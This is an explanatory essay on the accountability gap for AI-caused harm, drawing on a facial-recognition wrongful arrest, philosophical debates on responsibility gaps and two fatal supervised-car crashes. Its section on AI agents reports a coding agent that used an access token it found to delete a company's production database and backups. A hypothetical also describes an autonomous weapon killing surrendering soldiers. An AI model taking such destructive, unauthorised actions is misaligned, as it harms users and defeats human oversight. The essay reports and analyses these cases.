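# The accountability gap for harm caused by AI, and the human interventions and legal tools that could close it

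## What the accountability gap is and where people can intervene

An accountability gap exists when an AI system causes harm and no person or organisation is properly required to explain, repair or pay for it. The moral version is the responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm. The legal version is the liability gap, where existing law does not require anyone to compensate the victim. People can intervene by, for example, supervising a system, stopping it or undoing what it did, and the law can determine who pays when people fail to intervene.

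In 2025 Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank frauds in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Police in West Fargo had run the photograph on a fake identity card through Clearview AI, a facial recognition service with a database of billions of pictures scraped from the internet. It returned Lipps as a possible match. West Fargo passed the lead to the neighbouring city of Fargo, where a detective sought a warrant and a judge signed it. The charges fell in December, as Sottile reported in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes*, after her lawyer found bank records that put her in Tennessee at the time. By then, she says, she had lost her home and her car. (Part of her detention in Tennessee also concerned unrelated probation violations, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months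 after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.)

Everyone in this chain can point to someone else. Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched for the face in the banks' surveillance photographs, and that his department's leadership had not known about West Fargo's software. West Fargo's police replied that they shared the match at Fargo's request and never forwarded charges, according to a statement quoted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Vendors of such software attach disclaimers telling police to corroborate every lead, according to the complaint Lipps filed in September 2026, which Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* quotes. Fargo responded to the $10 million suit by saying that any fault "belongs to Lipps or to other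 parties the city doesn't control", according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. The city has asked for the case to be dismissed permanently, and that request was still pending on December 2, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### Causing harm, deserving blame, explaining and paying

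Arguments about cases like this one often confuse four things: causing harm, blame, accountability and liability. Causing harm is the least demanding, since it doesn't require wrongdoing. Clearview's software and the judge's signature both helped to put Lipps in jail. Blame requires that a person did wrong and had the intention, knowledge or control needed to attribute the wrong to them. Accountability is the duty to answer for one's conduct. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and they may face consequences. Liability is the duty to pay, and it can fall on somebody who did nothing wrong, such as a careful employer.

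In Fargo, some of these have already happened without the others. Zibolski said at a press conference which errors his department had made, so the public got at least part of an explanation. He apologised for the effect on public trust but, as MPR News noted, not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. The city denies owing her anything. If it loses, some or all of the money may come from its insurer, which had no part in the arrest.

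Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the responsibility gap is really several problems with different causes. They use the term broadly, for four failures:

- A culpability gap leaves nobody who meets the conditions for blame. An automated car crashes in circumstances that no driver, engineer or regulator could individually have predicted or prevented.
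- A moral accountability gap leaves people unable to give one another reasons for what they did. A doctor who relied on diagnostic software cannot tell her patient why she reached the diagnosis.
- A public accountability gap leaves citizens without an explanation from the state. A welfare agency decides on benefits with a contractor's software, and the contractor cannot or will not say why it went wrong.
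- An active responsibility gap exists before any harm does. A manager sincerely believes that her product benefits the public and that its effects on privacy are not hers to worry about.

Of the gaps, culpability seems to fit the Fargo case least. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports that, according to the complaint, a West Fargo investigator received the same lead and did not pursue a warrant. If so, the mistake was avoidable. The active responsibility gap fits better, since Fargo concedes in a court filing that its police department had no written policy on facial recognition and gave no in-house training in it.

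A measure that closes one of these gaps can leave the others open. A compensation fund would pay Lipps without explaining what went wrong. Better explanations of how the software matches faces would not have made anybody check where she was in May. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "solutionism" for the hope that new legal or technical tools will be enough by themselves. They also argue that blame matters even when money is available, because people who can legitimately escape blame have less reason to be careful, and a public with no proper target for its anger may look for a scapegoat. Philosophers still dispute whether a learning system can leave no one at all to blame, and *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split into two, one concerning knowledge and the other control.

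### Why AI strains the usual answers

Large organisations produced gaps of this kind long before AI. When many people each contribute a little to a bad outcome, it can be hard to find one who deserves the blame. This is known as the problem of many hands. AI increases the number of contributors. For a single automated car, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count a driver, a car maker, a supplier of digital systems, a separate machine-learning firm, other drivers whose data feed the system, and separate agencies for standards, traffic and licensing. The contributors may also be in different countries. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives false health information, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American provider's is unsettled.

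Opacity also contributes to the accountability gap. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, finds that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. The techniques for looking inside a model rest on large simplifying assumptions and can mislead. Providers also withhold, for commercial reasons, much of what they know about their training data and the problems they found in testing, so a claimant may lack evidence that exists.

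Developers do not specify in advance everything a model will do. They train it towards a mathematical objective that captures only part of what they want. Predicting the next word in a text, for instance, only partly overlaps with giving accurate and helpful answers. A provider may therefore be telling the truth when it says that nobody told the system to behave as it did. This makes it harder for victims who have to prove a design error, because there may be no faulty line of code to find.

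The last difficulty is speed, and it is greatest with AI agents, systems that plan and take actions with little human direction. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the whole production database and the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The cloud company Railway hosted the data, and its system let the same command delete the backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Four companies were involved, including PocketOS, but nobody had a chance to stop the deletion.

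When several agents work together, even finding the one that went wrong is hard. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) cites a benchmark called Who&When, on which the best methods that use a judge to read the logs identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time. Du and Chen add that those logs exist for debugging and that every party will contest them once money is at stake.

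Victims can already sue AI companies under the existing general law of civil wrongs or of contract. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether that law is adequate when harms are hard to trace to a design choice and responsibility is spread among model developers, application builders, deployers (the organisations that use a system in their work) and users.

### Where a person can intervene

A person can intervene at eight points, from the decision to adopt a system to the decision to get rid of it. Each intervention takes information, time and authority, and usually fails if any one of them is missing.

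| Intervention | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a system before use | Test results from realistic conditions; known limits | Weeks or months, before the organisation depends on it | Power to refuse or set conditions |
| Supervising it in use | What it is doing now, and what normal operation looks like | Steady attention, with a manageable number of cases | Power to step in without asking |
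| Overriding one output | Facts about the case from some other source | Long enough to check before the output takes effect | Freedom to disagree without penalty |
| Halting the system | A reliable warning sign | Less than the harm needs to spread | A working stop control and permission to use it |
| Reviewing a decision afterwards | The data, the reasons and the affected person's account | Room for a fresh look, before the damage becomes lasting | Power to change the result |
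| Reversing its effects | A record of what changed; backups | Before other people act on the wrong result | Control of the files, accounts or payments |
| Repairing the harm | Who suffered and what they lost | Soon enough to prevent further loss | A budget, and power to admit error |
| Withdrawing the system | The pattern across many cases | Before the next victims | Power to end its use, or to order others to |

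Approval is easy to skip. In the Lipps case, Fargo's leadership never considered West Fargo's software because it did not know about it. South Wales Police, by contrast, knowingly bought live facial recognition from a private company. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, the Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the force had not taken all reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the software was free of racial or gender bias. The court faulted the force for not finding out, even though no evidence showed that the software was biased, and did not accept the vendor's commercial confidentiality as an excuse.

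Fargo's detective had ample time to override the match, and nothing in the reporting suggests that he lacked the authority. If Zibolski's account is right, he lacked information, because he did not know that the search had used only the picture on a fake card. Better information might not have been enough, since people have a well-documented tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong (automation bias). At PocketOS, people had too little time to intervene, but they had a chance to prevent the deletion earlier by restricting the access token that the agent found. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the company had not realised how much that token allowed, though some details of the episode come from the chatbot's own account and deserve caution.

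People can review an algorithm's decision only if they have enough information to check it. Teachers in Houston challenged a privately developed algorithm that scored their effectiveness and could get them fired. In 2017 a federal court allowed their claim to proceed because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The school district settled and stopped using the system.

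Some kinds of harm can be reversed more fully than others. PocketOS eventually got its data back. Nobody can give Lipps back the five months she lost, and even the dismissal of her charges was provisional, because prosecutors could file them again. Only repair is still possible for her, and that is the subject of the lawsuit.

Withdrawing an AI system protects other people more than it does the victim. Fargo has stopped using matches from other departments' software. In 2020 a Dutch court ordered the government to stop using SyRI, a program that predicted which benefit claimants were likely to commit fraud. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, and Bengio and colleagues note that no one can recall the model.

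### The legal tools, and the missing remedy

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant has to show a duty, a breach of it, causation and harm. Failing to act can be negligent too. Du and Chen's auditing method sorts findings under those four headings, and it treats a supervisor's failure to order a required halt as a possible cause of an accident. An audit can also find that someone breached a duty but that the breach did not affect the outcome.

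Strict liability makes the defendant pay for harm without any proof of fault. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, so the dispute is about what was wrong with the product rather than how the company behaved. Vicarious liability makes one person or organisation pay for a wrong committed by another, most often an employer for an employee. It requires a wrongdoer, so it does little for a victim when no human did wrong. Courts and legislatures can also shift the burden of proof with a rebuttable presumption, a fact the court takes as true unless the other side disproves it.

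These rules assume that causation is linear, that carelessness can be proved and that a defect can be located. Tran argues that opaque, adaptive systems with many makers cast doubt on those assumptions, which is why interest is growing in presumptions and in strict liability for high-risk systems. Lipps' case depends on older law. Under the Supreme Court's 1978 *Monell* ruling, an American city is not liable for an officer's constitutional violations merely because it employs the officer. The claimant has to trace the violation to the city's own policy or custom, which can include a failure to train. Fargo's admission that it lacked a policy and training may therefore matter a good deal, although the city denies that its supervision was inadequate and the defendants also plead immunity. Lipps' suit names the city and the detective, but not Clearview or West Fargo.

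Voluntary principles for AI offer victims less than the courts do. Most include accountability, but Chatham House finds that they often use the word to mean impact assessments, audits or oversight, and that many don't provide for any remedy. Human rights law sets a higher standard, which covers reparation for the victim, accountability for those responsible and steps to prevent a repetition. To use such a remedy, people have to know that AI played a part in the decision, how it worked in their case and where to complain. Complaint systems also tend to handle a grave injury to a few people better than smaller injuries to many. This matters because an automated system can repeat one error across a whole population. Chatham House therefore recommends letting groups, or organisations acting for them, bring complaints against an entire system as well as against single decisions.

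## Whether anyone is responsible for what a learning system does

Angela Lipps went to jail at least partly because of mistakes that people could have avoided. Philosophers have argued more about cases in which everybody takes reasonable care and a learning system does harm anyway. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004).

Ordinarily, Matthias writes, the operator answers for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't. The manual tells the operator what to expect, which gives her the control that makes it fair to hold her responsible. But no manual can describe exactly what a machine will do if it changes its own behaviour as it learns. Set out in steps, the argument is:

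1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody has enough control over, or foresight about, some of the things that a learning system comes to do.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for those things.

Matthias assumes the third step and spends most of his paper on the second. One of his examples is a lift system in an office tower that keeps adjusting itself to the flow of passengers. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great expense. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this wait, though it may have a mathematical proof that average waiting times will approach the best possible. Such a system learns by trial and error, so its designer has to let it make some errors.

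Designers have less control over a system the more it relies on learning. A programmer who writes every line of a conventional program can find and fix any mistake in it. A neural network stores what it has learned as many numerical weights, and its designer can find out what it will do only by testing it. If the network keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date. Human supervision can't always make up for this, since the machine may have information that the supervisor lacks, or may work too fast for the supervisor to keep up.

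Matthias's example of software that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist supports his argument less well than some of his others. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, so they foresaw the kind of harm a healthy patient suffers from a frightening diagnosis. If nobody is to blame, it is because the risk was worth taking, and the maker of an ordinary X-ray machine could say the same. In a footnote, Matthias argues that this sort of foresight doesn't settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best is no guarantee against errors. Much of the later dispute depends on whether he is right.

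### An autonomous weapon

The best-known test of the argument is a hypothetical case in *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007). An aircraft controlled by AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft has a reason, perhaps the burden of guarding prisoners, but not one that could justify the killing. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI was in control.

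The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. More importantly, a truly autonomous weapon can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

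The commander seems a better candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for the shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts the same rule for the autonomous weapons of his day. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more a weapon does, the greater the risk of punishing an officer for a decision he did not control.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. An army could lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow holds that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and in a way that would call for sympathy and compensation if the offender turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever be able to suffer in this way. If one could, it would be a moral person, and sending it into battle in a soldier's place would still put a person's life at risk.

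Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is too independent for the commander to control and too young to bear full responsibility. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because respect for an enemy requires that somebody can answer for killing him, and his relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He thinks requiring a human to approve each attack would help only for a time, because air combat is becoming too fast for people and an enemy can jam the communications link.

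One objection is that if it is wrong to deploy the weapon, whoever deploys it deserves blame. Sparrow could reply that this is blame for taking a risk, which is much less serious than blame for a massacre. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, is more optimistic and argues that the military chain of command can already solve the problem by distributing responsibility among its members.

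### The wish to punish

Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) extended the worry to civilian life. He thinks the law can fill compensation gaps with strict liability, vicarious liability or a social insurance fund. A retribution gap, in which people look for a wrongdoer to punish but nobody deserves punishment, is much harder to fill.

Danaher's evidence that people have this wish comes from psychology. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's norms even when they lose something by doing so. They also tend to match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender was, even when they say they care about deterrence. But retributive punishment requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and the programmers of a robot that does something far outside their expectations are guilty of none of these. Any blame they do bear is divided among a large team. Fining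 the company may not satisfy anyone either. After the 2008 financial crisis, he notes, the public wanted individual bankers punished as well as banks.

A strict believer in retribution could argue that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this. The gap he describes is that people want someone punished even when nobody deserves it, and he expects this to produce scapegoats and weaken trust in the courts. Manufacturers could also exploit the gap by designing robots that draw blame away from the company. In studies he cites, people blamed a robot more when it acted more independently, and less when it explained what it was doing or looked less human.

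One way to fill the gap is to make senior managers answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. Danaher replies with the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Allies executed for crimes his soldiers committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know of the crimes. Kraaijeveld argues in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) that the intuitions behind the wish for retribution do not deserve the weight people give them. Even if he is right, people will probably go on having those intuitions, and Danaher's worry about scapegoats depends only on that.

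### Tracing responsibility to earlier choices

The most natural objection is that people had plenty of control, but earlier. In a doctoral thesis, Porter traces responsibility for unforeseen harm to the people who decided to delegate the task to a machine. The newest version, Hilbert's *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), starts from the engineering fact that no machine-learning system can begin to learn until somebody has given it an objective, a measure of success to optimise. Other people then make further decisions, and Hilbert sorts all these decisions into five layers.

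| Layer | What people decide | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system learns to optimise | Investors and the developer |
| 1. Training and alignment | The data, architecture and feedback that shape its behaviour | The developer |
| 2. Deployment | Its purpose, audience, instructions and safeguards | The provider and the deployer |
| 3. Use | What to ask of it, including deliberate misuse | The user |
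| 4. Duty of care | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Users and operators |

At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the conduct was intentional under some description, whether it caused a harm of a foreseeable kind, and how much of the responsibility to assign to it. The answers are matters of degree. For example, someone who sets out to cause a particular result is more culpable than someone who only should have known it might happen.

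Hilbert deals with unpredictability by comparing a language model to a die with a huge number of sides. The maker of an ordinary die chooses how many sides it has and how they are weighted, though not how any roll will land. If a rare run of rolls would cause damage, the maker can foresee that it will happen to someone, and has to design against it or warn about it. Likewise, an AI company chooses the process that produces a model's words, though not the words that a given user sees.

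This contradicts Matthias's footnote about the lifts. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is about 630,000 people. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them. But having published it, OpenAI can hardly say it never expected such users, even if it couldn't identify any of them or predict their conversations. Hilbert seems to be right on this point, since we blame a drunk driver without asking whether he could foresee which pedestrian he would hit.

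Hilbert, who has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, thinks existing law is enough for most cases but concedes four gaps:

- When several companies build one system, it is hard to work out each one's share. American law on cleaning up toxic waste offers a model, since it makes each contributor liable and leaves it to show otherwise.
- A victim may be unable to prove fault inside an opaque model. Hilbert suggests a rebuttable presumption of defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm.
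- Product law looks at the moment of sale, but some dangerous behaviour appears only afterwards. The law could say more clearly who has to monitor the system and respond.
- Lawsuits take years. Hilbert wants a specialised regulator that can act before harm spreads.

These are all problems of evidence and institutions. He says the chain of intention itself would break only if a system could replace its own objective with one that did not derive from any earlier human input, and no existing system can do that.

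The best reply is that people can intend each step that leads to a harm without being to blame for it. The lift's designers intended to shorten waiting times, but that hardly makes them culpable for the executive's lost deal. Hilbert himself grades culpability by what each person knew or should have known. If people at every layer took proper care and nobody could reasonably have expected that kind of harm, no one is culpable. Blaming the team as a whole doesn't obviously help either. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that developers, managers and data scientists who come and go share only their involvement with a machine, which isn't enough to make them a single moral agent. Tracing therefore makes the gap much smaller than Matthias supposed, but some of it remains.

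### Answering for something one did not control

Other critics reject the first step of the argument, that responsibility always requires control. *Owning Decisions* treats knowledge and control as conditions for blame and sanctions in particular. Answerability, the duty to give reasons to those affected, may require less of both.

Tigard builds on this idea. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* he denies that technology creates a gap, and in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* he describes what people do when they hold someone responsible. Someone hurt by a careless friend tells the friend she is upset, hoping for recognition, an apology and better behaviour. A manufacturer can provide these things even if it did not control the harmful act. It could tell the stranded executive how the lift system balances one passenger's wait against another's, apologise, and set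 a maximum wait.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply a stricter version to AI agents. They imagine a research leader whose agent sorts and answers dozens of her emails an hour. She can't check each one without losing the agent's benefit. They argue that she still has to answer for what it does, even if she was not at fault, because she had a chance beforehand to take precautions by setting its rules and deciding when it must ask her.

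Those who think the gap exists can reply that this changes the subject. Sparrow asked who deserves punishment for the soldiers' deaths, and establishing who must explain those deaths doesn't answer that question. They can also reply that the explanation may be poor. A manufacturer can explain why it chose a design and what it tested, but if the model is opaque, it may be unable to explain why the system acted as it did in a particular case. The first reply seems correct but not very damaging, since many victims may want an explanation more than someone to blame. The second is more serious, because victims gain little from someone who is obliged to explain the harm but can't.

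A person might also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check" for whatever a military robot does. This partly meets Sparrow's worry about fairness, since the signer has agreed to the risk. The promise can oblige the signer to explain, resign or pay, but it can't make them guilty of a massacre they neither ordered nor foresaw. The arrangement also needs a volunteer, and without the requirement of high standing, an organisation could choose one with very little power.

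The third step, that the machine cannot be responsible, has critics too. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that Sparrow is mainly asking whether a machine can deserve punishment, and that blame can mean other things. Even if a machine can be blameworthy in some weaker sense, this is a poor substitute for a responsible human. The machine can't compensate anyone unless the law gives it assets, and its maker would have every reason to encourage people to blame it. (Proposals to give AI agents legal personhood, such as Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, rest on practical grounds and don't depend on the machine being guilty of anything.)

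### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers question whether responsibility gaps matter. Peter Königs, one of the sceptics listed in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, regards the alleged gaps as unproblematic. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that a gap need not be a problem. People already live with accidents that are nobody's fault. Matthias himself gives the example of an ordinary remote-controlled Mars rover that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the loss.

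Danaher has since come to welcome some responsibility gaps. His *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* considers choices in which every option wrongs someone. If two patients need the last ventilator, a doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years, even if she chose well. Handing such decisions to a machine could spare people that burden, but it would create a responsibility gap.

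But the benefit goes to the people who would otherwise have to decide, and the harm may fall on the dead patient's family. Unlike the case of the rover in a hole, this case involves bereaved relatives, who can accept that no one is guilty and still want to know why the machine selected the other patient. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people who can escape blame have less reason to be careful, and this concern applies most strongly to companies that can choose how much control to give up. Matthias now emphasizes power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that anyone who wants to close the gap has to take on the big technology firms, naming Google and Apple, as well as rich people who "can afford to ignore every rule".

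### Paying without blame

Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, and concludes that a manufacturer who cannot predict a machine's behaviour can be neither morally responsible nor liable for it. The legal half does not follow. Under strict liability, a legislature could make the lift company pay for the missed meeting without finding it at fault, even though it could not have foreseen that delay. A compensation fund can go further and pay without establishing what caused the harm. Hilbert notes that about 60% of awards from the American vaccine injury fund come from settlements, where the government does not decide whether a vaccine was to blame. So nobody has to resolve the philosophical dispute before deciding who pays. The dispute matters much more for punishment, because the law ought not to condemn people for what they could not have prevented.

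Criminal guilt is also often very hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt when many people built an opaque system. Canato (2025), in *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, therefore prefers strict liability outside the criminal law, together with restorative justice, which relies on dialogue and repair. The dialogue matters because an insurer could pay the families of Sparrow's soldiers without their learning who sent the weapon or why, and an apology from the insurer would mean very little to them.

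## Two fatal crashes in supervised cars: Tempe 2018 and Key Largo 2019

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber paid to sit in the driver's seat and take over if necessary, was looking down. On April 25, 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee bent to look for his phone while his Tesla's Autopilot was on. The car ran a stop sign and crashed, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Arizona prosecuted Vasquez but not Uber. In Florida, a civil jury divided the fault between McGee and Tesla.

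### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates transport accidents to prevent new ones, but does not assign legal fault. Uber gave it the car's data and video. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's own driving system added, which used radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

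| Seconds before impact | The driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Looking down |
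| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as Vasquez takes the wheel, at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

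The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was crossing the road steadily. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

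Uber added the one-second hold because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the hold began. If the system could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limit of about 0.7 g, it would slow the car gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

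The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with the factory braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got broadly similar results on a closed course with a crash dummy pushing a bicycle.

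Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash too. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. Vasquez looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud, 2023) reports her lawyers' claim that the show was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on a company phone. She had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its records contradict that. She later pleaded guilty, so no jury decided which phone she was looking at.

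### What the Board blamed and whom Arizona prosecuted

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the lapse in monitoring that occurs when an automated system nearly always works. The other contributing factors it named were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The state did not require companies to apply for permission to test with a person in the car.

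Uber's self-driving car division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second employee in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The recordings they did watch between April 2017 and February 2018 showed 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber therefore had evidence of the problem before Herzberg died, though investigators found no sign that it had ever reviewed a recording of Vasquez.

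Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019, Yavapai's chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought the evidence or the law was lacking. She sent the rest of the case back to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

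Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed it, the court could reduce her felony to a misdemeanor. Her lawyer argued at the hearing that Uber should share the blame, because with only one employee in the car a crash was bound to happen eventually. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road, according to Billeaud. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and closed its testing programme in Arizona, as Fortune (2019) reported.

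### Whether Vasquez was a moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Vasquez's case fits the part about blame well. She was the only defendant, and Uber's role in the crash came up in court only as a reason to give her a lighter sentence.

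Vasquez fits the part about control less well. Her car had a working brake and steering wheel, she had trained for three weeks, she knew that Uber banned phones, and she had a clear view of Herzberg for several seconds. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anybody to respond instantly in such a situation. It is unreasonable if the person has to wait for an alert that comes 0.2 seconds before impact, but her job was to watch the road, which would have given her much more time.

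But Uber controlled how much depended on her. It switched off the Volvo's automatic braking, delayed its own system's braking, removed the colleague who might have noticed Herzberg or told Vasquez to put the phone away, and rarely checked on its operators. Vasquez could not change any of this, and she may not have understood how little protection remained if she looked away. It seems fair to say that she deserved some blame but took all of the criminal blame, so the term describes the outcome of the case better than it describes her conduct.

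### How the Florida jury divided the fault

McGee was a customer, and his car was an ordinary 2019 Model S. Autopilot could keep it in its lane and match its speed to traffic, but the driver had to supervise at all times. According to Electrek (2026), the car passed the stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck the couple, who were standing beside it. McGee had also been pressing the accelerator, which Tesla's supporters consider important because it overrode Autopilot's speed control.

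The lawsuit, Benavides v. Tesla, relied on product liability. The plaintiffs argued that three missing safeguards made the design defective:

- a restriction that kept drivers from using Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not designed it;
- a camera that checked whether the driver was paying attention;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

They also claimed that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers about the danger of relying on Autopilot. According to Quimbee, a publisher of case summaries, Tesla answered that McGee alone caused the crash, and that it had told drivers in the owner's manual and on-screen messages to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.

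In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The Miami Herald reported that it was the third Autopilot case to reach a jury in three years and the first that Tesla lost. The jurors valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla owes only 33% of each amount.

| | Total loss | Tesla's share (33%) | McGee's share (67%) |
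|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59.00 million | $19.47 million | $39.53 million |
| Angulo | $70.00 million | $23.10 million | $46.90 million |
| Together | $129.00 million | $42.57 million | $86.43 million |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so for his share they get only what he agreed to pay, which may be far less than $86 million. Dividing fault by percentage can therefore leave victims undercompensated when the person with the larger share of fault has less money.

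This public finding exists partly because Tesla chose to go to trial. It had settled many similar cases or persuaded courts to dismiss them, but Fortune (2025) reported that it refused these plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. The trial also showed how much a victim depends on the company's records. Tesla produced some evidence late, which it said was a mistake. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash.

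### The appeal

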